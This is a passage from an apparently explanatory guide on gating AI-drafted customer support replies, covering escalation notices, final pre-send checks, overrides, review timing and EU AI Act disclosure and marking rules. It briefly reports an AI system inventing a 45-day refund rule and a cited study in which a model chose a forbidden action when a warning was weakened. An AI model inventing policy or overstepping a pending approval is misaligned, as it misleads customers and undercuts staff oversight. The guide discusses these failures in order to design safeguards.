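The reason code needs an explicit instruction if something must not happen yet. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain in which one language model identified a missing approval, another wrote the handover and a third chose an action. In one set of tests where the handovers had weakened the warning, the third model chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Restating which approval was missing lowered this only to 73.4%, but adding a label that marked the action as blocked lowered it to zero. The third model had been told that mere caveats do not block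 an action, so a person would probably do better. Still, a busy colleague could easily read "approval pending" as a formality, and "do not offer a refund before approval" is harder to misread that way.

### Both notices for the refund question

The staff notice goes to the supervisor as an internal note. The names, dates and times are invented.

> - Request: "Can I still get a refund on my earlier order?"
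> - Reason: NO_SUPPORT. No source covers late requests. Please decide whether to make an exception. Nobody should promise or refuse a refund until you have decided.
> - Facts checked: The "Refunds" article sets a 30-day limit and has no rule on late requests (gate, 7 October, 09:14). The order record shows delivery on 28 August, 40 days ago (Tom Reed, 09:25).
> - Actions taken: Nobody has acted on the refund. Today's reply answers her questions about her parcel and her address.
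> - Promises made: Today's reply says you will email her a decision by 5 p.m. on 8 October. It does not say she will get the refund.
> - Deadline: 8 October, 5 p.m.
> - Owner: Priya Shah, who accepted the case at 09:28.

The customer notice is the second paragraph of the reply that Tom Reed sends:

> Your parcel is at the local depot and should arrive tomorrow. To change your address, open "My account", choose "Addresses" and select "Edit". The refund period for your earlier order has ended, so I have asked my supervisor, Priya Shah, whether we can make an exception. She will email you her decision by 5 p.m. tomorrow, 8 October. You don't need to do anything until then.

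Neither notice includes the invented 45-day rule. The customer's version also leaves out the reason code and the failed AI answer, because telling her about the AI system is a separate decision. It avoids friendly phrases such as "I'll get your refund sorted", which she could reasonably take to mean that the refund is approved.

Priya Shah accepts the case before the reply goes out. If the reply went out first and she turned out to be on holiday, the customer would already have her name and a deadline.

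### What studies of handovers have measured

In customer support, the only evidence that handover summaries help the people who receive them comes from claims by vendors and their customers. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examined documentation for products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, which shows that the products pass context to the next person but not that the person understands the case. *Save time and avoid repetition with AI Summaries* (2025), a customer's post on Intercom's forum, calls the feature "a massive time-saver" but gives no figures. An iTnews article drawing on Twilio research recommends a concise summary over a raw transcript but measures neither.

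The closest study with human raters comes from emergency medicine. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,600 patients who moved from the emergency department to a hospital ward. On a five-point scale, AI-written notes averaged 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for physicians' notes. The AI-written notes posed no critical safety risks. The scores don't measure what the next clinician did after reading the notes.

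There is better evidence on format, but only for AI systems that take over from other AI systems. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 unfinished tasks with different records of the earlier work. The model met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with a structured record, 42.8% with a prose summary no longer than that record, and 57.9% with the full history. People may respond differently, but the result gives some support for writing notices with fixed fields instead of a paragraph of prose, and for linking to the whole conversation.

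### Internal notes that reach the customer

Public replies and internal notes often share one text box. GitLab's *Agent Workspace* describes an editor with a switch between the two. A support agent who forgets to switch can email the customer a staff notice containing a reason code they won't understand, such as "NO_SUPPORT". Searching sent messages for reason codes will find other cases, and checking for the codes before a message is sent can prevent new ones. Having the software write the staff notice directly into an internal note also helps, because nobody has to paste it.

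The opposite mistake, saving the customer notice as an internal note, is harder to spot because the case looks answered to colleagues while the customer hears nothing. The software can look for cases that have a promised reply time but no message sent to the customer since the transfer.

Too many people may be able to read a note even when it is in the right place. Intercom advises companies to leave credentials and unnecessary personal data out of its background field because any colleague with access to the conversation can read that field.

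### A promise of follow-up with no owner

Some settings let a company tell a customer that a case has been transferred when it hasn't. Zendesk's "Custom escalation" method adds a label or sets a field for analysis, but doesn't send the case to any particular destination. The same step includes a message to the customer, so a company could promise a reply from a colleague when only a label has changed. In the version of Intercom's AI system for companies that use other help-desk software, an escalation that no workflow handles doesn't open a conversation for staff, so the company's own platform has to bring in a person.

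People can leave the same gap. At Sourcegraph, another software company, *Case Transitions* asks engineers to tell the customer that a colleague will take over and then to unassign themselves. They also put "NEEDS TRANSITION" in the case title, which makes the case easy to spot, but nobody is responsible for keeping the promise until someone takes the case. GitLab's approach is safer because overloaded engineers must get the new person's agreement before they reassign a case.

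When no one is assigned to keep a promise to a customer, the company usually finds out when the customer writes again to ask what happened. A daily list of cases with a deadline but no owner would reveal the problem sooner.

### One question, two escalations

A case can reach two supervisors if the AI system escalates it and a support agent, seeing that the refund question is still open, escalates it again. A retry after a timeout can also send the case twice if the first transfer worked but its confirmation was lost. One supervisor may then refuse the customer a refund while the other grants it.

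A record of the first transfer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues checked 114 runs in which the AI system had a structured record of a completed address update, and it repeated the update in two of them. The software should give each open question its own transfer number and block a second transfer while the first is open. The agent can add a note to the open transfer instead.

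### Summaries that repeat the invented rule

The customer never received the 45-day sentence, so a summary of her conversation alone should not contain it, but a summary that also draws on the AI system's unsent work could. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that a failing AI system hand over its partial outputs and a summary of its "thinking process". That could help a person repair a half-finished task, but here the supervisor might read that the customer qualifies under a 45-day rule. The supervisor could then approve the refund as if existing policy covered it, without realising that it needs a decision.

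If a number or condition in the staff notice appears in neither the customer's message nor the listed sources, it may have come from the withheld draft. Software can prevent this by filling in the notice from the gate result, where the draft field is empty when an answer is withheld. If a language model writes any part of the notice, it should receive only the messages and the sources, and its text should pass through the gate.

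If the AI system has already told the customer a false rule, that rule belongs under "Promises made", with a warning: "On 5 October, the AI system told her that we accept late refunds for 45 days. No source supports this." Ada's *Transcript summaries* describes handover summaries that cover every message between the customer and the AI system, and such a summary could repeat a wrong answer as though it were settled policy. Leaving the answer out would be worse, because the customer may be relying on it, as Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot.

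### Urgent cases in a draft queue

On the human-gated path, an escalated case can sit in the same queue as routine drafts, so a customer who reports a threat from a delivery driver might wait behind forty questions about parcels. Zendesk's AI system for email stops replying once it marks a case as escalated, and the company advises businesses that use it to set up a workflow that finds open cases with that mark. Without this workflow, the customer may hear from neither the AI system nor a person.

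The Alibaba experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* suggests that chats transferred to staff late are hard to rescue. When software escalated a chat because the problem exceeded the AI system's abilities, customer ratings were about the same as in similar chats that staff had handled alone. When it escalated a chat because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. These transfers tended to come late in the chat, and staff sent fewer messages after them than after other escalations. When staff stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, ratings fell by 0.52 points. Timing probably explains only part of the difference, because frustrated customers may give low ratings however soon a person arrives. The experiment also didn't test the wording of notices.

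A threat or a mention of self-harm should therefore skip the draft queue and alert a named person at once. GitLab has its engineers warn the colleague on call as soon as a case looks likely to become an emergency. A support team can find missed cases by measuring the time between the gate's "escalate" result and when a person first opens the case. It should look at the longest waits, because an overnight wait would barely change the average across hundreds of routine transfers.

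## Editing, approving and sending the reply

Tom Reed, the support agent in the refund example, has two AI-written answers in his reply box and a notice beside it about the refund question. The gate has checked those two answers, but he can still edit them, and it hasn't checked what he will write about the refund. The human-gated path therefore needs a set order of steps for the agent and another check at the end.

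### From opening the draft to sending it

1. Read the customer's message before the draft, and note each question. An agent who starts with the draft will find two good answers and may not look for a third question.
2. Check the draft's claims against the linked sources. Anything about money, dates or the customer's rights deserves a click on the source, even if it sounds right.
3. Answer what the gate withheld. If nobody can answer yet, tell the customer who will, and when.
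4. Edit the wording.
5. Approve the whole message, including the recipients and attachments.
6. Let the software run a final check on exactly what the agent approved.
7. Send it, with no chance to edit between the check and the sending. If the check finds a fault, the agent goes back to step 4.

This order puts facts before wording because most corrections are likely to be factual. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed AI-drafted notes from 200 medical consultations. Clinicians most often changed facts, such as the tests ordered (40.0%) and the medicines prescribed (27.3%), and rarely changed the language style (7.2%).

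Careful checking can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians who reviewed faulty message drafts for Biro and colleagues did far worse. One likely reason is that clinicians checking notes remember the consultation, and a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. A support agent has no similar memory of the refund rule and has to rely on the linked article instead.

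### Why the final text needs its own check

The gate result carries a fingerprint of the draft, which stops matching as soon as the agent changes a comma. From then on, nothing has checked the text as it stands. An agent can introduce several faults while editing:

- The withheld text comes back. The agent may open it to see what was wrong and copy a sentence, or ask another AI program for help and get the same invented rule.
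- Personal data enters the reply. An agent with two orders open in neighbouring tabs can easily paste the wrong customer's address.
- A marker such as {EMAIL} stays in the text.
- A shorter sentence loses its condition. "You can return unopened items within 30 days" becomes "You can return items within 30 days".
- A correct reply goes to the wrong person, or includes an internal note in the quoted messages below it.

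The final check should therefore cover the recipients, attachments and quoted messages as well as the new text, and it has to come after the last point at which anyone can make a change. Muhammad's *Drafts as a Human Approval Gate for Agent Email* describes one way to arrange this, in which the AI system can write drafts but has no code for sending them, and only the reviewer's software can send. The mail service then applies fixed rules to every outgoing message, including approved ones, and can refuse to deliver to certain addresses. The post promotes a product from Nylas, an email software company, and does not show how well the design works.

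Running the whole gate again would produce too many alarms. At T-Tech, researchers could verify only 74.8% of the claims in replies written by staff, and those replies contained about three claims each. If the claims were independent of each other, a check that flagged every unverified claim would interrupt

1 − 0.748³ ≈ 58%

of replies. Many of those claims were probably true, and agents who see a warning on every second reply will learn to click past it. The final check should look for a source only when a claim commits the company to something, such as a refund, a delivery date or an exception to a rule.

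### Replies made stale by a newer message

Suppose the AI system drafts the parcel answer at 09:14, and at 09:40 the customer writes that the parcel has arrived but the box is empty. Tom Reed, who is still working on the refund question, then sends an email saying that the parcel should arrive tomorrow. The reply is useless to the customer even though every sentence in it passed the gate.

Muhammad recommends checking just before sending whether the conversation contains a message newer than the draft and, if it does, returning the draft to the AI system. If the software dates the draft by its last edit, an agent who edits it after a new customer message arrives will make the draft look up to date, even if they never saw that message. It is safer to record which customer message the agent last opened and to block sending if a newer one exists.

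Returning the draft to the AI system would also throw away the agent's edits. The software should keep the edited text, show the new message beside it, and let the agent decide what to change. If the customer only wrote "Thanks!", the agent can quickly confirm that the reply still applies.

Facts in the draft can go out of date even when no new message arrives. The software should check the parcel's status again before sending the reply and warn the agent if it has changed. It should also warn the agent if someone has updated the refund article since the gate compared it with the draft.

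Two agents working from the same queue may approve the same reply at the same moment, so the software must accept only one approval. In the product Muhammad describes, the second attempt to send fails, which prevents a duplicate. Unreviewed drafts can also pile up unnoticed. Muhammad suggests an alert based on the age of the drafts as well as their number, since a customer may be waiting on a forgotten draft even when the queue is short.

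### What blocks sending, and who may override it

A fault should block sending if nothing the agent might know could make the message right. If the agent could have information that the gate lacks, a warning is usually enough. When the agent may be right but a mistake would be expensive, the software can block the message until an authorized person records a reason for sending it. The table lists proposed rules for a shop.

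| Fault in the final reply | Effect | Who may override it, and what they record |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover marker, block message or reason code | Block | Nobody; the agent removes it |
| Hostile code | Block | Nobody |
| Another customer's personal data | Block | A privacy specialist, who records why this customer may have it |
| Newer customer message that the agent hasn't opened | Block | Nobody; the agent reads it |
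| Withheld claim pasted back | Block | The agent, by linking a source that supports it; otherwise nobody |
| Refund or exception outside the rules | Block | A supervisor with authority over the amount, who records the decision |
| "We have cancelled your order", with no cancellation on record | Block | A team leader, who records who cancelled it and when |
| Changed number or condition with no source | Warn | The agent, who names the source |
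| Question left unanswered | Warn | The agent, who selects a reason, such as "answered by phone" |
| Clumsy or overlong wording | None | No override needed |

Even simple rules need adjusting to the business. A software company often sends curly brackets on purpose when customers ask about code, so its check for leftover markers must look only for the help desk's own markers. A shop that delivers gifts has a similar problem with addresses, because the buyer and the recipient may both be customers.

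An override should cover one fault in one version of the text, and any later change to that passage should cancel the override. The agent can choose from four reasons: the gate missed a source, the agent has a fact that isn't in the records, someone with authority has approved an exception, or the check misread the text. Each reason needs a detail that a colleague could verify, such as a link or the name of the person who approved the exception. "Customer is waiting" isn't an option, because an agent in a hurry can always send a short message saying when the answer will come.

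Suppose Priya Shah, the supervisor, decides to grant the late refund. Her email says, "We have made an exception and will refund your earlier order." The final check finds no article that allows this, so she records:

> - Fault: refund outside the 30-day limit
> - Reason: exception approved
> - Approved by: Priya Shah, 8 October, 11:20
> - Covers: refund for this order only
> - Text: the version with fingerprint e90b36

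Her decision permits the refund, but it doesn't make the 45-day rule true. If someone pastes the old sentence back into the reply, the software should still block it, because the customer could rely on it for her next order. The software also shouldn't use the record as a source for other drafts.

Larger sums may justify a second reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions, with a set procedure for disagreements. It also asks organisations to write the power to override into the job description and to record and analyse every override. The checklist is meant for self-assessment, not as a test of compliance, and a parcel shop needs only some of it. But any support desk can use its warning that a system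 is flawed if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. A high override rate could also mean that the gate is too strict or that agents are careless, and finding out which is a matter for monitoring.

### Replies that convey a decision about a person

Some replies tell a customer that the company has closed her account or rejected her insurance claim. If software made that decision, data protection law may require a person to have been involved in it, and an agent's approval of the email may not be enough.

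The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published a draft test. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful if the person:

- reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- is able to influence that outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to change it;
- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
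- considers the relevant data behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision before the company applies it. Checking an occasional sample isn't enough, and the company should keep a record of what the person did. These criteria determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", which brings extra duties. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that UK rules in force since 5 February 2026 allow more such decisions than before but require safeguards. The ICO opened a consultation on its guidance in March, so the details may change.

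EU law has a similar test. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the EU guideline that a company can't avoid the rules by fabricating human involvement, but notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes involvement meaningful.

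Most support replies fall outside these rules. A reply that gives a parcel's location doesn't make a decision about a person. If software refuses a refund only because 30 days have passed, it is applying a rule that people set, which the ICO does not treat as a separate decision by the system. But a system does make a decision if it refuses a refund because it predicts from a customer's purchase history that she is dishonest. The extra duties would then depend on how seriously the decision affects her. The ICO's examples of what to consider include access to a bank account, credit and insurance. Refusing a refund on a pair of shoes probably has too small an effect, although the ICO stresses that context matters.

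A support desk risks having an agent review an email without anyone reviewing the decision it communicates. Suppose a bank's fraud system freezes an account and an AI system drafts the message to the customer. The agent can make the message kinder, but can't unfreeze the account and may not be able to see why it was frozen. That fails at least two of the ICO's criteria, however carefully the agent edits. If a company relies on human involvement, someone with the necessary authority should review the case before the freeze takes effect and record a decision before the AI system drafts the message.

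### Making people think before they accept a draft

Authority is of little use if the agent approves drafts without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested how much extra thinking steps, known as *cognitive forcing*, can help. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system suggested an answer and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, while others also had to complete an extra step, such as waiting for the suggestion to appear.

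| When the AI system named the wrong ingredient | Suggestion with explanation | With a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| People named the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The extra steps had a fairly small effect on following wrong suggestions (*d* = 0.36, measured in standard deviations) and a larger effect on correct answers (*d* = 0.66). Even so, they recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and without the steps. They also rated the system with the steps as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5).

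A more recent experiment used writing tasks, which are closer to support work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI system that produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental effort. Combining the exercises seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. People nevertheless found the "what if" exercise more helpful, so a company that chooses an exercise by staff preference may pick the less effective one.

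Neither experiment involved support agents, who would see the same step many times a day and might soon complete it by habit. The results support asking a single question about what the draft assumes, and only where a mistake would be serious. For a refund promise, the software could ask, "What allows this refund?" and offer three answers: an article, a supervisor's decision, or "I don't know". For the first two, the agent would have to link the article or name the supervisor, and that entry could also serve as the override record. A box labelled "I have checked this draft" requires less thought, since an agent can tick it without opening anything.

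### The time that review takes

Extra questions add to the work of reviewing replies, which is already considerable. The best measurements of this work come from hospitals, where clinicians can start from an AI draft or a blank page. In an early pilot at Stanford, which ran for five weeks in 2023, clinicians used drafts for about 20% of their replies and saved no time. However, those who completed surveys before and after the pilot reported less mental load and exhaustion.

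A longer study in New York found a small time saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and better instructions to the AI system raised use from 12% to 20% during the study. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Staff chose when to use a draft, so some of the 24-second difference may be because they used drafts for easier messages.

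The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply. In a rough calculation for 1,000 messages, staff send 200 replies and start 19.4% of them from a draft, so they use 39 drafts and save about 16 minutes in total. Glancing at each of the 961 unused drafts for one second would cancel that saving. If the system drafted only the 200 replies that staff send, staff could spend almost six seconds on each unused draft before losing time overall.

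*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) shows how clinicians spend their time on replies, based on an analysis of 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands.

| Median time in seconds | Blank page | Draft mostly discarded | Draft partly or fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 | 54 | 53 |
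| Writing or editing | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Total | 157 | 171 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft wrote faster, but they took longer to begin, probably because they had two texts to read. The difference in total time between them and clinicians who started from a blank page was too small to rule out chance. More than half of those who started from a draft discarded nearly all of it.

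Dartmouth's warning that editing may take longer than writing rests on weaker evidence than these timings. In the underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the editing by having a language model compare each draft with a clinician's own reply and count what the clinician would have to add or delete. They did not time anyone or send drafts to patients, and they used most of their 146,000 conversations to train models.

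The best commercial model would have reduced the editing by 26% on 100 partly synthetic messages. A reply by another clinician would have reduced it by only 24% on 40 of those messages. The measure therefore reflects differences in judgement and taste as well as faults. Support replies about a fixed refund rule should vary less, but agents can still spend minutes rewriting sound sentences in their own style. A company can save some of that time by telling agents that they don't have to make these changes.

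Drafts from newer models may need less correction. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. On a four-point scale, where lower scores mean less editing effort, drafts from the medical records company Epic averaged 2.38, compared with 1.46 and 1.41 for two newer set-ups. These scores reflect the clinicians' impressions rather than measured editing time, and people may also check a draft less when it seems to need little editing.

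### Messages that should get no draft

Since a draft costs time even when nobody uses it, the AI system shouldn't write one for every message. NYU Tandon likewise suggests drafting only for messages that are likely to benefit. At a support desk, four kinds of message are good candidates for leaving out:

- Messages that need no reply, such as thanks, automatic out-of-office notes and duplicates.
- Messages for which a draft would stay hidden anyway, such as forbidden topics or a request for a person.
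- Messages that convey a decision about a person that nobody with authority has reviewed yet.
- Messages that leave out a fact the agent needs. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. A short prompt such as "Ask for the order number" may help more than a full draft built on a guess.

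Tim Burdick, a physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time with drafts of shorter messages, but that longer drafts can contain incorrect details. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. A support desk could use its editing records to find the topics where agents delete most of the draft, and stop drafting replies on those topics first.

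The agent should still be able to request a draft, which must pass the gate like any other. The software must also keep the decision not to draft separate from the decision not to reply. It could easily mistake a message that begins "Thanks, but it still doesn't work" for a thank-you note. If the case stays in the agent's queue, the agent spends time writing one reply, but if the software closes the case, the customer gets no answer.

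## Deciding whether the sent reply discloses AI use

The AI system wrote nearly all of two of the three answers in Tom Reed's reply, but the reply goes out under his name and the customer can't tell from the email. European Union (EU) law requires an AI disclosure when software answers customers by itself, but generally not when a support agent checks a draft and sends it. On the human-gated path, the shop can therefore usually choose whether to tell her.

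### A label, a statement and a record

Disclosing AI use to customers is easily confused with labeling AI-written drafts for support agents and with recording who wrote what. The shop needs the labels and the record even if it decides not to tell customers about AI use.

A reply box can hold text from an AI system, a saved reply or a colleague's unfinished draft. Without a label, an agent may mistake an AI draft for a colleague's work and check it less carefully. Each AI-written passage should keep its label while the agent edits, because someone else may have to finish the reply. The label, like the notice about a withheld answer, should appear beside the text rather than in it.

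EU law probably doesn't require this label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat the use of AI as obvious, with no notice needed, when an internal assistant's users are trained staff who know they are using AI. But agents who know that the help desk uses AI still may not know which paragraphs of a reply it wrote.

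The record is for questions that come up later. A customer may ask whether a person wrote the email, or the shop may discover that the AI system has been giving a wrong address and need to find everyone who received it. For Tom Reed's reply, the record could be:

> - Parcel answer: AI system, unchanged
> - Address answer: AI system; Tom Reed changed the opening words
> - Refund paragraph: Tom Reed
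> - Approved by: Tom Reed, 7 October
> - AI disclosure sent: "AI helped to write this reply. Tom Reed checked it and sent it."
> - Disclosure rule: version 2

The record includes the exact disclosure because the shop may later change the wording. If the shop sends no disclosure, the record should show that and the rule that led to the decision.

### Adding the statement at approval

A developer may find it easiest to have the AI system end every draft with "This reply was generated automatically". That sentence becomes false once Tom Reed rewrites the draft. If he notices, he will delete it, and after a week he may delete it from every draft out of habit. Deleting it is harmless unless the law requires the shop to disclose AI use, and he can't tell from the draft whether it does.

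The sentence may also come from the vendor. Makers of AI programs that carry out tasks on their own can't always know in advance whether a program will deal with people directly. When they can't, the European Commission says they should design the program to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so. A system built this way could open a draft with "I'm an AI assistant", and the customer would read that above Tom Reed's signature. The shop should ask the vendor for a setting that turns the announcement off for drafts and leaves it on for automatic replies.

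The software can select a true statement about AI use only once it has a record of which path the reply took, who approved it and how much of the AI's text is left. It should therefore add the statement when the agent approves the message, just before the final check, so that the agent can see the email as the customer will see it.

People should write the possible statements in advance, in every language the shop uses. Agents shouldn't be able to edit them, but they need a way to report a wrong one. The final check can also search the rest of the message for stray phrases such as "as an AI", which would contradict the statement below.

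Email replies quote earlier messages, so if Tom Reed writes the next email entirely by himself, the old statement may still appear in the quoted text underneath. Naming the sender and date in the statement makes it clear which message it describes.

### What EU law requires when a person sends the reply

The main rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name, such as a shop that builds its own chatbot. If a shop uses a vendor's product unmodified, the vendor is usually the provider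 and has to build in the notice.

Whether the duty covers a support email depends on whether the AI system interacts "directly" with the customer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines an interaction as direct if the AI system itself communicates with the person and no human acts as an intermediary. Its example of indirect contact is customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate. When a service mixes AI answers with human ones, the AI answers need a disclosure unless they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors".

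The mere possibility of human review doesn't exempt a company from the duty to disclose AI use. The European Commission warns against using it to avoid the duty, and *Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reaches the same conclusion. The table applies this to some common arrangements. Rows marked "probably" are inferences from the guidelines, which don't discuss those cases.

| Arrangement | Does the customer have to be told? |
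|---|---|
| The AI system sends an email by itself | Yes |
| The AI system sends replies, and staff read some of them later | Yes |
| A draft goes out after ten minutes unless an agent stops it | Probably, because no person sends it |
| An agent approves 25 drafts at once without opening them | Probably, because nobody has properly reviewed them |
| An agent checks a draft against its sources and sends it | No |
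| An agent writes the reply after an AI search finds the article | No |
| A fixed out-of-office message goes out | No, because it isn't AI |

The passage on mixed services doesn't define "properly reviewed", which leaves the most doubt about the human-gated path. The Commission does define human review for a different rule, on published text. That definition requires a person with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and check the facts, and a cursory approval isn't enough. A support desk would be wise to use the same standard. An agent who approves a refund answer in six seconds probably doesn't meet it.

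One conversation can also contain both kinds of reply. If the AI system answers the customer's first email by itself and Tom Reed answers the second, only the first reply needs a disclosure. The software has to set disclosure for each message, because a single setting for the whole case would be wrong for one of the replies.

The exception for obvious cases is unlikely to help companies. The European Commission limits it to situations that leave "almost no doubt" about the nature of the interaction, and lists help-desk chatbots among the systems that don't qualify. Giving an automated system a human name or photograph makes the exception even harder to use.

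The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities are likely to follow them. In a July notice, the European Commission (2026) said it planned to approve the content first and formally adopt the guidelines once the translations were ready. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers the translations.

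Other EU rules may still require an email sent by a person to mention AI. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, companies that use such a system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. Consumer law also prohibits misleading customers about the main characteristics of a service. If a company charges extra for "human support", sending AI drafts that its staff barely read could plausibly break that rule.

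The answer may be different outside the EU. California's AB 3030, for example, covers AI-written messages to patients and has its own exception for human review, and some US states have chatbot laws that can apply to customer service. Meeting the European test doesn't show that a reply complies with any of these laws, so a company with American customers has to check each one separately.

### Hidden marks in AI-written text

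The second paragraph of Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that people can find out that AI produced it. This rule has no exception for text that a person has reviewed, so the maker of Tom Reed's drafting tool has to mark its drafts even if he reads every word.

The customer doesn't see the mark, which could be a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words), information attached to the file, or a log entry that the provider can later compare with a text. The provider must also make a detection tool available to people who may receive the text. The mark doesn't count as an AI disclosure, and it is still needed when the reply includes a visible one.

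Some AI help with writing is exempt. The European Commission gives these examples:

| AI task | Must the provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | No |
| Translating a text | No |
| Polishing the style slightly without changing the meaning | No |
| Summarising a text | Yes |
| Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change | Yes |

If Tom Reed writes the refund paragraph himself and has software correct the spelling, the paragraph needs no mark. If he types "no refund yet, ask Priya, tomorrow 5" and the software turns it into a polite paragraph, it probably needs one, because the software has written most of what the customer reads.

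A narrow exemption also covers strictly technical text that stays inside a company. Drafts to customers don't qualify because they are meant to leave the company. An AI-written internal note that summarizes a customer's complaint may not qualify either, because it's unclear whether such a summary is strictly technical.

The mark may not survive when an agent edits the draft. Copying text between programs can remove attached information, and heavy rewriting will probably weaken a watermark. The duty to mark falls on the provider, so the shop probably doesn't breach it through ordinary editing. But the Commission encourages those who pass on AI-generated content to preserve the marks, and a shop has no good reason to remove them deliberately.

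The marks also make it unwise to deny that AI was involved. A customer who is told that Tom Reed wrote every word could run the email through a detection tool and learn otherwise. But a positive result doesn't show how much he checked or changed. The Commission says that the marking process shouldn't handle information about the content's creator, and providers don't have to keep a full history of a text. Only the shop's own record shows what Tom Reed did.

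### Answers that anyone can read

Article 50's exception for human review is in its fourth paragraph, which covers AI-written text that a company publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. Such text needs a visible label unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exception does not cover support emails, although a company could easily assume that it does.

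A support email needs no label under the fourth paragraph, whether or not it meets the exception. The European Commission doesn't count private correspondence as published, even when people write it for work.

Public replies may need a label. Suppose a customer comments on the shop's social media post that a phone charger has overheated, and the AI system drafts a public reply about which chargers are safe. Anyone can read the reply, and consumer safety is on the Commission's list of matters of public interest, so the shop must label it or make sure that the exception applies. A help article about a product recall raises the same question, but an ordinary product description usually doesn't.

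The exception applies only if the reviewer checks the facts, and the shop should publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. The exception lapses if AI changes the substance after the review. An agent who approves the reply about the charger and then clicks a "shorten" button has to review it again.

### Dates and fines

All three duties will apply by December 2026. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, postponed only the duty to mark text generated by older systems.

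| Duty under Article 50 | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, for old and new systems |
| Mark AI-generated text, for systems first sold or used from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, for earlier systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Label published text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

For an older product that both chats with customers and drafts replies for staff, the extra four months apply only to the marking requirement. The requirement to tell chat customers that they are talking to AI has applied since August.

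National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority.

A shop that buys its software should ask the vendor how it marks drafts and whether it has signed the Commission's code of practice on AI-generated content. Signing is voluntary, but it gives vendors an accepted way to show they meet the rules on marks and labels. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

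### Should the shop tell customers anyway?

The most obvious reason to disclose AI use is honesty. A customer who gets an email signed by Tom Reed will assume that he wrote it. If the shop would be embarrassed for her to find out that he didn't, it should probably tell her, even though many people now expect companies to use AI and a signature on a business letter has never proved that the signer wrote it. Tom Reed also has an interest in disclosure, because he is signing sentences he didn't write.

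A customer may also read an answer more carefully if she knows that AI wrote it. The Commission says one purpose of the duty to disclose is to let people judge how far to trust what they read. A warning seems less useful to customers if support agents catch most faults before sending a reply. But if agents miss 70% of faults, as in the earlier calculation, customers have almost the same reason to be careful with a reviewed reply as with an unreviewed one, although the law treats the two very differently.

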